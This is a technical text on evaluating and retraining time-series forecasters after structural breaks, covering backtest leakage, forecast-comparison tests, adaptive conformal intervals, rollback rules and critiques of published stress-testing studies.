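*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) compared eleven ways of estimating a model's future error on 62 real series. It computed each estimate from the first 70% of a series and compared it with the actual error on the rest. Shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series. On the 31 non-stationary series it was among the worst, and hold-outs, either single or repeated at random dates, were best. This is only limited support for using a single hold-out after a break, because the series were not chosen for having a break just before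 the forecast origin. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise the study for using models that could not handle non-stationarity. They add that ordinary cross-validation can work once a transformation has made the data stationary.

Rolling-origin evaluation can also mislead if the owner looks only at the overall average. The table compares one-day-ahead forecasts from an expanding window and a 20-day rolling window in the running example at d = 5.

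| Days forecast | Avoidable MSFE, expanding window | Avoidable MSFE, 20-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 80 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 81 to 100 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| All 50 days | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Tomorrow | 17 | 5 |

Over all 50 days the two windows look almost equally good, although the shorter one is much better for forecasting tomorrow. It helps to report the post-break days separately and to give recent test periods more weight. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) reports a simulation in which cross-validation with equal weights chose the worst of four configurations once the record was long, while cross-validation with weights that declined with age did not. But if old conditions recur, the most recent test period may not be the most relevant.

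A global model can be validated on series left out of training or on later dates. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) found that using left-out series picked the best model more often. Later dates are still the better choice when the size of the error matters most. Neither test can account for a break after the data end, which is one reason to add synthetic stress tests.

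### Leaks that flatter a backtest

A backtest has leakage when it uses information nobody had at the forecast origin. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), which audits a benchmark for changing networks, gives a rule that applies equally to time series. Every outcome has an availability time, the earliest moment by which everything it summarises has happened. A model may use the outcome only for predictions made at or after that time.

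Pipelines that handle breaks have several ways to violate this rule:

- The analyst locates the changepoint with later data. Suppose d = 20 and an offline search on all 100 days supplies the break date for the backtest. The forecast for day 83 then averages days 81 and 82 only, and its avoidable MSFE is 50, compared with 382 for the full history. On day 82, CUSUM would usually not have raised an alarm yet.
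- The analyst tunes a penalty, threshold or window length on the test period. The "oracle" settings in the benchmark by van den Burg and Williams had this advantage.
- The code scales, smooths or decomposes the whole series before splitting it. With d = 20, the mean of all 100 days is 104. A model frozen on day 80 that predicts this mean has an MSFE of about 356 after the break, compared with about 500 if it predicts the mean of the first 80 days.
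- The test uses revised figures. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that GDP for December 2000 may differ between data retrieved that month and data retrieved a year later. Archives of US and European data keep the successive versions for this reason.
- The inputs arrive too late. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole day. It cannot run before midnight, when the people who need the forecast have gone home.

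Online updating adds a leak that affected several well-known results: the model is evaluated on values it has already trained on. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) illustrates this with an input of five values and a horizon of four. At time 10, the model reads the values for times 3 to 7 and predicts times 8 to 11, although three of those four values are already known. At time 11, it trains on all four outcomes. The evaluation at time 12 covers times 9 to 12, three of which the model has already trained on. In the corrected setting, the model predicts times 11 to 14 at time 10, and the full evaluation is possible only at time 14.

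*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2024) measures how much this leak lowers forecast error. Zhao and Shen updated three neural forecasters after every step, in one run with outcomes already available and in another with outcomes from the future. Mean squared error was 107% higher on average without the leak. The table shows their results for ETTh2, a set of hourly transformer measurements.

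| Model | 24 steps, leaky | 24 steps, honest | 96 steps, leaky | 96 steps, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 | 1.087 | 6.213 |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 | 0.993 | 8.257 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 | 4.367 | 5.770 |

Leaking future outcomes into the updates makes OneNet the best of the three, but PatchTST is the best without the leak. Zhao and Shen interpret the gap as evidence of drift between the last complete outcome and the forecast. Drift may explain part of the gap, but at a 24-step horizon the leaky update also trains on 23 of the 24 values that the next forecast must predict.

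Without the leak, online updating may not help, as *Act Now* (2024) also warns. Lau and colleagues reran simple updating with properly delayed outcomes. On ETTh2 with a horizon of 48 steps, updating raised the error of the linear model DLinear from 3.39 to 6.25 and lowered that of PatchTST from 6.57 to 5.72. Every comparison should therefore include the frozen model.

Time-series foundation models may have been pretrained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Excluding the test series from pretraining does not solve this, because a model trained on German share prices from 2020 has learned the shape of the COVID-19 crash and can reproduce it when forecasting American shares over the same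 weeks. Well-known past breaks are therefore poor tests of how such a model will handle the next one. *TS-Arena* (2025) avoids the problem by registering forecasts before the outcomes exist.

### Too few days since the break

Even a backtest without leaks may contain too few post-break days to show whether the retrained model is more accurate than the old one. The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, divides the average difference between two models' losses by its standard error. At the 5% level, a result beyond ±1.96 is significant.

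Take the running example with d = 5, and freeze both models today. The full-history forecast is 101, so it is off by 4, and suppose the new model correctly predicts 105. If tomorrow's noise is ε, the difference in squared error is

(4 + ε)² − ε² = 16 + 8ε.

This averages 16 with a standard deviation of 80. After n days the test statistic is therefore about 16 / (80/√n) = √n/5, which reaches 1.96 after 96 days. At that point the test has only a 50% chance of a significant result, and reaching an 80% chance takes about 196 days.

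| Shift d | Error of the full-history level | Average loss difference | Standard deviation | Days until the statistic averages 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 384 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| 10 | 8 | 64 | 160 | 24 |
| 20 | 16 | 256 | 320 | 6 |

In practice, the wait is longer because the replacement model is imperfect. A model trained on the 20 post-break days has an average advantage of 12 instead of 16, which roughly doubles the number of days needed.

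A test for bias in the old model needs much less data than the Diebold–Mariano test. The old model's errors average 4 with a standard deviation of 10, so testing whether they average zero takes only about 24 days. The Diebold–Mariano test compares the old forecast of 101 with the new forecast of 105, and these are equally accurate if the true level is 103. The data therefore have to show that the level is above 103, not just above 101.

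Waiting for significance also lets forecast error accumulate. In every row of the table, the excess squared error reaches about 1,540 units by the time the statistic averages 1.96, about ten times the retraining cost of 150 used earlier. Using a 5% test assumes that a needless switch is much worse than a late one. That may be true for a forecaster that controls a power station, but a shop can usually act on weaker evidence.

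### Running, combining and rolling back

While the evidence is weak, the owner can run the old and retrained models in parallel, with both forecasting every day but only one used for decisions. If the system stores each forecast before the outcome is known, no later data can leak into the comparison. The forecast used for decisions can still influence the outcome. A shop that orders 101 units because the old model forecast that number cannot sell 105, so its sales record will make the old model look right even if customers wanted 105. The shop should therefore record unmet demand as well as sales.

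The owner can also average the two forecasts equally, which limits the damage if either model is wrong. The weights can then move towards whichever model has the smaller recent losses, as in Kim and colleagues' method.

A rollback rule should be in place before the new model goes live. One simple rule keeps a running total of the new model's daily squared error minus the old model's, and restores the old model if the total reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 600, the old model forecasts 101 and the new one forecasts 105. If the new forecast is right, the total falls by 16 a day on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 600 is at most 5%. If the level instead returns to 100 on the day of the switch, the total rises by 24 a day on average and reaches the limit after about 25 days.

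A long successful period would leave this total far below zero and delay a later rollback. A floor at zero, as in CUSUM, prevents that, but it causes an occasional false rollback in the long run. Capping each day's contribution stops one recording mistake from triggering the rule. The old model also has to keep running and receiving new inputs so that it is available for a rollback.

### Choosing a test

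Several formal tests compare forecasts or check their stability, and they answer different questions.

| Test | Question | Weakness after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | Did both models have the same average loss over the whole test period? | Opposite differences before and after the break can cancel out |
| Giacomini–White | Were the two methods equally accurate, including the errors in their estimated parameters? | An average over the whole period can still hide a reversal |
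| Fluctuation | Was one model better during any part of the period? | Short windows are noisy and long ones mix regimes |
| One-time reversal | Did relative accuracy switch at some date? | A recent switch leaves few days to judge it by |
| Forecast breakdown | Did one model's own loss change? | It involves no comparison with a replacement |

Many tests in the Diebold–Mariano tradition compare accuracy "in population", meaning with the true parameter values. The Giacomini–White test (2006) compares forecasts made with estimated parameters, which is the relevant comparison for retraining. In the running example with d = 2.5, a model with a break is correct in population, but in practice it forecasts no better than a model fitted to the full history. A conditional version of the test also checks whether information known today, such as a recent alarm, predicts which method will do better next.

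When the average loss difference between two forecasts changes over time, the Diebold–Mariano test overestimates the noise and can miss real differences in accuracy. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu) shows this and proposes a modified statistic. For forecasts several steps ahead, the standard error also has to allow for autocorrelated errors. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) finds that the estimated variance is then often negative, which leaves the test without a usable result.

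*Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi) proposes the fluctuation and one-time reversal tests. The fluctuation test divides the average loss difference by its standard error in a moving window over the test period, then compares the largest absolute value with a critical value that accounts for the search across windows. The one-time reversal test tries every date as a possible switch and keeps the strongest result. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) suggests applying standard break tests, such as sup-Wald, to the loss differences.

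Rossi applies the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. Since 1973, a random walk has had an MSFE of 0.0245 and a model based on interest rates has had one of 0.0249, a difference that is not significant under the usual tests. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards, and the later period is the one that matters to someone choosing a model today.

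Rossi also warns against testing for parameter breaks instead of measuring accuracy. Suppose y = βx + ε and a forecaster always predicts zero, so that its MSFE is the variance of ε plus β² times the variance of x. If the variance of ε is 100, the variance of x is 10 and β = 1, the MSFE is 110. If β doubles and the variance of ε falls to 70, the MSFE is still 110. If instead β and the variance of ε keep their original values but the variance of x rises to 40, the MSFE rises to 140.

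A forecast-breakdown test follows the losses of a single model. Giacomini and Rossi's version of 2009 compares its average loss on the training data with its average loss afterwards. According to Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, that test loses power if the analyst gets the break date wrong. Perron and Yamamoto's version of 2021 searches for the date:

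1. Fit the model on the first m observations and leave it unchanged.
2. Compute its squared errors on all later observations.
3. Use a sup-Wald test to look for a change in their average.
4. Repeat for a range of values of m and keep the largest statistic.

The model has to stay frozen because refitting would adjust it to the break and hide part of the change. The same thing happens when a detector monitors a forecaster that adapts quickly.

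Kreye and Sibbertsen extend Perron and Yamamoto's test to series with long memory, such as electricity prices, in which the influence of a shock fades so slowly that ordinary variation can look like a break. In their simulations, the original test raised too many false alarms for every kind of long memory they tried. The new version uses a variance estimate and a dating method suited to long memory, and its false-alarm rate was on average closer to the intended level, though slightly too low. It detected a breakdown in forecasts of European electricity prices linked to the energy crisis that began in 2021, while the results for the United States were mixed.

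A forecast breakdown doesn't prove that the model needs changing, because a variance break also raises squared errors. If only the variance has changed, the owner should revise the prediction intervals instead of the model.

### Prediction intervals after a break

A prediction interval should contain the outcome with a stated probability, called its coverage. With a forecast of 100 and noise of standard deviation 10, the 90% interval runs from 83.6 to 116.4. Its coverage falls to 86% if the level rises by 5, and to 36% if it rises by 20. If the level stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, coverage falls to 59%.

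Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a quantile of past forecast errors. It does not assume a particular distribution for the errors, but it does assume they are exchangeable, and a break violates that assumption. Right after a break, nearly all the past errors come from the old regime, so the interval is too narrow.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the width using recent misses. Let α be the target miss rate, for example 10%, and αₜ the rate used to set the interval on day t. After each outcome, the update is

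αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. The next table follows the method after a shift of d = 20, with γ = 0.05. The forecast stays at 100, and the widths come from the old errors.

| Day | αₜ | Interval | Outcome | Result | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
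| 81 | 0.100 | 100 ± 16.4 | 118 | Miss | 0.055 |
| 82 | 0.055 | 100 ± 19.2 | 125 | Miss | 0.010 |
| 83 | 0.010 | 100 ± 25.8 | 112 | Hit | 0.015 |
| 84 | 0.015 | 100 ± 24.3 | 127 | Miss | −0.030 |
| 85 | −0.030 | Unlimited | Any | Hit | −0.025 |

Once αₜ is zero or negative, the interval includes every possible value, which lasts seven days here. A smaller γ makes this less likely but leaves the intervals too narrow for longer. The method also leaves the interval centred on the wrong level, so it complements a retrain or an intercept correction but cannot replace either.

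The guarantee covers the average over time. For any data, if αₜ starts at 0.10, the share of misses over T days differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05, that bound is 19 percentage points after 100 days and 1.9 after 1,000, so it is too loose to be useful in the first weeks after a break.

Later methods are designed to react faster. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes several that change how the interval responds to recent outcomes, including one based on control theory. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow adaptation partly to leaving earlier predictions fixed when the model changes, and proposes adjusting them retrospectively. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) combines adaptive intervals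 with a model that predicts which state the process is in. On six synthetic and real datasets, this method had better coverage and adapted faster than existing ones. It probably works better for recurring regimes than for new ones.

A retrained model needs new prediction intervals. Its errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its forecast errors, so intervals based on them would be too narrow. A 90% conformal interval requires at least nine errors from days the model did not train on, which would take almost half of the 20 post-break days. If only the level has changed, the owner can train on all 20 days and estimate the spread from the old model's errors before the break. If the variance has changed, those errors are out of date, and the first intervals will have to be rough.

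## Testing a whole pipeline against breaks

Validation compares two fitted models at a single date, but a pipeline produces many models over several years. Testing it therefore means running the whole pipeline and simpler retraining rules on the same data and comparing the results. Even a pipeline with a good detector and a good refit may perform worse than refitting on a rolling window without break detection.

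### Comparisons that a fair study needs

The running example (80 days at level 100, then a shift of d, with noise of standard deviation 10) can serve as a small test. Each strategy uses a plain average to make one-day-ahead forecasts for the 60 days after the break. The alarm strategy keeps the average of the first 80 days until CUSUM detects the shift, then refits every day on all post-break data. The calculation assumes the alarm comes after the average delays given earlier (38, 10 and 4 days) and the pipeline dates the break correctly. The table gives the total avoidable squared error.

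| Strategy | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 1,575 | 6,075 | 24,075 |
| Retrain daily on all history | 922 | 3,519 | 13,906 |
| Retrain every 10 days on the last 20 days | 592 | 1,468 | 4,970 |
| Retrain daily on the last 20 days | 479 | 1,018 | 3,170 |
| Switch to post-break data at the alarm | 1,044 | 1,196 | 1,888 |
| Make the same switch on a random day | 899 | 3,186 | 12,337 |
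| Make the same switch at the true break date | 493 | 568 | 868 |

A baseline that never retrains shows how much harm a break does if nobody reacts, but it is too weak to be the only comparison. At d = 5 the alarm strategy beats it by a third but does worse than every other strategy in the table, so a study that compared only these two would report a success.

Retraining daily on all history adds new data without discarding old data. The gap between this strategy and the 20-day rolling window measures the benefit of discarding old data. The rolling window does this without a detector, so a detector is useful only if it beats the rolling window. Here the alarm strategy beats it only for the largest shift.

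Comparing the pipeline with one that retrains on a fixed schedule tests whether its gains come from its alarms or just from retraining often enough. Researchers should tune the schedule's interval on earlier data as carefully as they tune the detector's threshold, because an arbitrary interval makes the schedule a weak baseline.

Comparing a detector with a baseline that retrains equally often but at random dates shows how much the detector's timing matters. At d = 20, switching at the alarm instead of on a random day cuts the total from 12,337 to 1,888. At d = 5, the random day is better because it comes after about 30 days on average, while the alarm comes after 38. Kwak and colleagues ran a similar check on PILOT with evenly spaced retrains.

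Comparing the pipeline with a version that is given the true break date shows how much it could still gain from better detection. At d = 20 the difference is 1,020 units, all of it due to the detection delay, because both versions use the same data once they have switched. However, using the true date does not guarantee the best forecasts. At d = 5 the 20-day window does slightly better than the true-date version, because an average of only one or two days after the break is very noisy.

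A pipeline with several parts also needs ablations, which replace one part at a time. Retraining on the last 20 days whenever the alarm goes off tests the choice of window, and retraining monthly with the original window rule tests the alarm. The test period should also include stretches without breaks. Over 60 such days, the 20-day window has a total avoidable error of 300, compared with 75 for the frozen forecaster.

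### A study of retraining with PELT

*Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues, 2025) tests a pipeline that uses PELT to search a model's inputs for changepoints, drops all data before the last one and trains on the rest. The real data are 26,287 hourly readings from an office building at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2018 to 2020, with electricity use as the target. The paper also uses a synthetic hourly series of interest rates with sudden and gradual changes.

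On each dataset they trained a small neural network and a Lasso regression, a linear model that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. One version of each model learned from the whole training period and the other only from the last segment. Both versions then forecast the same later data. The table gives the mean absolute error.

| Model and data | Whole training period | Last segment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
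| Neural network, building | 0.244 | 0.178 | 27% |
| Neural network, synthetic | 0.293 | 0.164 | 44% |
| Lasso, building | 0.418 | 0.135 | 68% |
| Lasso, synthetic | 0.336 | 0.228 | 32% |

Pawar and colleagues report in their abstract that the network's error on the building data fell by 44% and its R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the forecasts explain) rose by 39%, but their detailed results show a 27% fall and a 4% rise. The 44% matches the network's result on the synthetic data, and the 39% is close to the Lasso's gain in R² on the building data.

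The second version of the Lasso also had extra inputs, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training window. These inputs included additional past values on the building data and polynomial terms on the synthetic data. Electricity use usually changes little from one hour to the next, so the extra inputs could explain much of the 68% reduction.

That leaves the network's 27% as the most informative result on real data. But Pawar and colleagues fitted both versions before the test period and updated neither during it. They compared a long training window with a short one, which provides no evidence about when to retrain.

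The missing comparisons could change the conclusion. Training on fixed windows of several lengths would show whether the changepoint mattered or whether any recent stretch of data would have done as well. The latter is a real possibility because PELT flagged seasonal changes in the building's electricity use, which recur every year. Retraining on a fixed schedule during the test period would show how the pipeline compares with ordinary maintenance, and retraining at random dates would test whether its timing matters. For the synthetic series, the researchers could also run a version with the true break dates, since they inserted the breaks themselves.

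### Monitoring against robust methods

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) made a much fuller comparison in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*. Their pipeline monitors an autoregression with a version of CUSUM. After an alarm, it waits a few periods, then gradually shifts weight from the full-history forecast to one that uses only data since the alarm. They compared it with "robust" methods, which give old data less weight without trying to detect breaks, including rolling windows, averaging over all windows and exponential weights.

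In simulations with one break or none, monitoring was safe but gained little. When the intercept jumped from 0 to 1.6, monitoring lowered the root mean squared error by 9% compared with using the full history. Averaging over windows lowered it by 21%, and a 20-period rolling window lowered it by 32%. Without a break, monitoring did no worse than the full history, averaging did 1% worse and the rolling window did 9% worse.

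Some design choices put monitoring at a disadvantage. The pipeline treated the date of the alarm as the date of the break, so its post-break model used none of the data from between the break and the alarm. The simulations also ended 40 periods after the break. A 20-period handover therefore left little time for the new model to improve the forecasts, and the researchers' alternative, a 60-period handover, could never finish.

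Eklund and colleagues then tested the methods on 94 UK and 97 US quarterly economic series. The table gives the average root mean squared error relative to an autoregression that uses the full history. Monitoring here uses a 40-quarter handover, and the exponential weighting gives each quarter 95% of the weight of the quarter after it.

| Test period | Monitoring | 40-quarter rolling window | Average over windows | Exponential weights |
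|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.914 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.043 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 | 0.984 |

Averaging over windows had the lowest or joint-lowest average error in four of the five periods. The gains were larger in the UK, where Bai and Perron's test found breaks in 33 series, compared with six in the US. In the first US period, all four methods did worse on average than using the full history, and averaging over windows was significantly worse for 12 series and significantly better for none.

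Monitoring's main advantage was that it rarely did much harm. Across the UK series, its error was at most 5% higher than that of forecasts using the full history, compared with 30% for averaging. But in the last US period, its error was up to 62% higher, compared with 11% for averaging. Eklund and colleagues conclude that monitoring brings too little improvement to recommend it over the robust methods.

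### Break models against rolling windows

Another approach is to build breaks into the forecasting model and estimate the chance of a new one. In *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared ten such models with simpler methods, mainly rolling and expanding windows, on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series. They re-estimated every model with each new observation from around 1980 onward.

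A break model had the lowest root mean squared error in 85% of the quarterly series when forecasting one quarter ahead, and in 67% of the monthly series when forecasting one month ahead. The margins were small, with the best break model beating the best simple method by 1.3% on average in the quarterly data. There were also ten break models and only seven simple methods, so a break model would come first 59% of the time if every model had an equal chance.

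Bauwens and colleagues call the 1.3% average difference insignificant based on a miscalculated test statistic. They divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the 39 differences, which gives −0.79. Dividing by the standard error of the average gives about −5. The corrected statistic overstates the evidence, because economic series move together and the researchers picked the best model in each group after seeing the results. Break models still show a small advantage, but it may partly reflect this selection.

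The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored the whole forecast distribution by the probability density it had assigned to the actual outcome. The simple methods were best in roughly 80% of the quarterly series and almost all the monthly ones, and rolling windows were best most often. The researchers attribute the reversal at least partly to differences in the spread of the forecasts. They also suggest that their break models may forecast worse because they force the coefficients and the noise variance to change on the same date. A shop's choice of method could therefore depend on whether it needs only a sales figure for tomorrow or has to set its safety stock.

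### Controlled tests with synthetic breaks

Real series contain few large breaks, and nobody knows how they would have continued without them. A simulation can produce the same series with and without a break. The software by Sprangers and colleagues draws the random numbers for the base series separately from those for the break, so the two copies are identical up to the date of the break.

This pairing removes much of the noise from a comparison. If a frozen forecaster in the running example is tested on a shift of d = 5, its squared error on a day with noise ε is 25 + 10ε higher in the shifted copy than in the unshifted one. This difference has a standard deviation of 100, compared with 224 for two unrelated series, so a paired test needs only a fifth as many series for the same precision.

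The paired-series test described earlier compared three forecasters but no retraining policies. The same pairs could also test a pipeline. The shifted copy would show how much the pipeline gains after a break, and the unshifted copy would show how much harm its false alarms do. The software can also add isolated spikes and missing blocks, which a good pipeline should ignore.

Simulation can also separate errors that retraining could fix from those it could not. In *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the known generating process to calculate the ideal forecast, which they call the oracle. A forecast's avoidable error is its squared distance from the oracle.

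In the running example, if the standard deviation of the noise rises from 10 to 15, the MSFE rises by 125, and retraining can't remove any of that increase. A shift of d = 5 raises a frozen forecaster's MSFE by only 25, and retraining can eventually remove nearly all of it.

Lin and colleagues tested 24 forecasters. When a simulated process began to switch between states more often, 14 of them had larger squared errors even though their forecasts were closer to the ideal. In a system of four linked series, strengthening the links increased the errors of six models, but only 0.7% to 3.9% of the increase came from forecasts moving away from the ideal. A detector that monitors forecast errors could raise an alarm in such cases, and retraining would then achieve very little.

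Lin and colleagues also tested whether their own findings would replicate. After a first round with ten random seeds, they selected five patterns and fixed the test for each before running three new batches. One pattern appeared in every new batch, another reversed in every batch, and the other three did not appear consistently. Ten seeds are evidently too few for researchers to trust a pattern they noticed only after looking at the results.

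### Faulty inputs are different from breaks

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six datasets by corrupting their inputs in four ways, each at five levels of severity. Two kinds of fault are brief:

- a shock to one series that also distorts its timing
- a shock that breaks the usual relations between series

The other two are more persistent:

- a change of regime that also causes gaps in the data
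- a sensor failure that spreads to other variables

Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.544). Brief faults raised errors by medians of about 4% and 0.1% and left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. The two persistent faults raised errors by medians of about 18,000% and 1,400%, and accuracy on clean data no longer predicted which models would do well.

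Three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the largest average errors on faulty inputs. TimesFM's error averaged 555 times its error on clean inputs, while LSTM, an older recurrent network, had a 7% rise in error. But which model is most fragile depends on the measure. The correlation of −0.544 uses each model's median increase in error, and by that measure iTransformer ranked last for robustness and Moirai tenth.

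TS-Fault does not show how well these models cope with a structural break, because Zhao and colleagues changed only the inputs and kept the original future as the forecasting target. Suppose the last 20 readings in the running example average 120. If the sensor is faulty and the true level is still 100, a forecaster frozen since day 80 is right, and one trained on the last 20 days is 20 too high. If the true level has changed to 120, the frozen forecaster is 20 too low and the other is right.

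A model that relies little on recent inputs will therefore score well on TS-Fault and do badly after a break. LSTM may be such a model, since its error on clean data was 42% higher than TimesFM's. The faults are also extreme, raising the mean squared error from 1.2 to 130 for a forecast that repeats the last value. The benchmark is useful for a team worried about broken sensors, but a team choosing a retraining policy needs tests in which the outcome changes as well as the inputs.

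### Tests modelled on real failures

In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), three of the TS-Fault researchers, make a broader case for realistic tests. Their example is Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. Heating demand reached a record while power generation froze and sensors failed. Adding independent noise to clean data cannot reproduce this sequence, because the events had a common cause and some led to others. The researchers propose that each test state its scenario, the rule that alters the data and a measure of difficulty. Its settings should have a practical meaning, such as the length of a sensor failure.

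A shop could simulate a competitor opening next door. Sales might fall by 15% over three weeks, with a larger drop at weekends, while returns delay the final figures. Repeating the test with falls of 5%, 10% and 20% would show how large the change must be before an alarm does better than a rolling window. In the running example, that size is between d = 10 and d = 20.

Newly constructed scenarios also reduce, but don't eliminate, the advantage pretrained models gain from training on the test data. But the designers have to imagine each failure in advance, and a pipeline tuned to their scenarios may do badly when a different failure occurs.

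The best strategy depends on how often breaks happen in practice, which synthetic tests cannot show. For d = 10, the 20-day rolling window beats the alarm strategy in the 60 days after a break, with a total of 1,018 against 1,196. Over a 360-day year with only one such break, the rolling window's total rises to about 2,520 and the alarm strategy's to 1,570, provided that there are no false alarms. A single false alarm adds roughly 1,000 to the alarm strategy's total, because the pipeline retrains on the unusual days that triggered it. A benchmark with a break in every series would therefore favour the rolling window, even though the better choice for the shop would depend mostly on the number of false alarms.

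Real data show which breaks occurred, but may contain fewer separate events than they seem to. If a lockdown affects 1,000 shops in the same week, a test on all of them provides evidence about only one event, however precise the average looks. A convincing study would use simulations to measure the effect of each part of the pipeline, then test the whole pipeline on several real breaks with different causes.

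### A checklist for reading such a study

1. Which opponents did the pipeline face? A rolling window and a tuned calendar are the minimum.
2. Did every strategy use the same model, inputs and tuning effort?
3. Did the researchers try the same number of retrains at random or evenly spaced dates?
4. Did they test the detector and the choice of training window separately? In a simulation, did they also include the true break date?
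5. Could the pipeline have known every changepoint, threshold and outcome at the time it used them?
6. How many separate breaks does the test contain, and how much quiet time lies between them?
7. Did the outcome change at the break, or only the inputs?
8. Do the results show errors after breaks, errors in quiet periods and the worst cases, as well as the overall average?
9. If users need prediction intervals, did the researchers score those too?
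10. Does the advantage hold for new series or random seeds, and is it large enough to cover the cost of the extra retrains?
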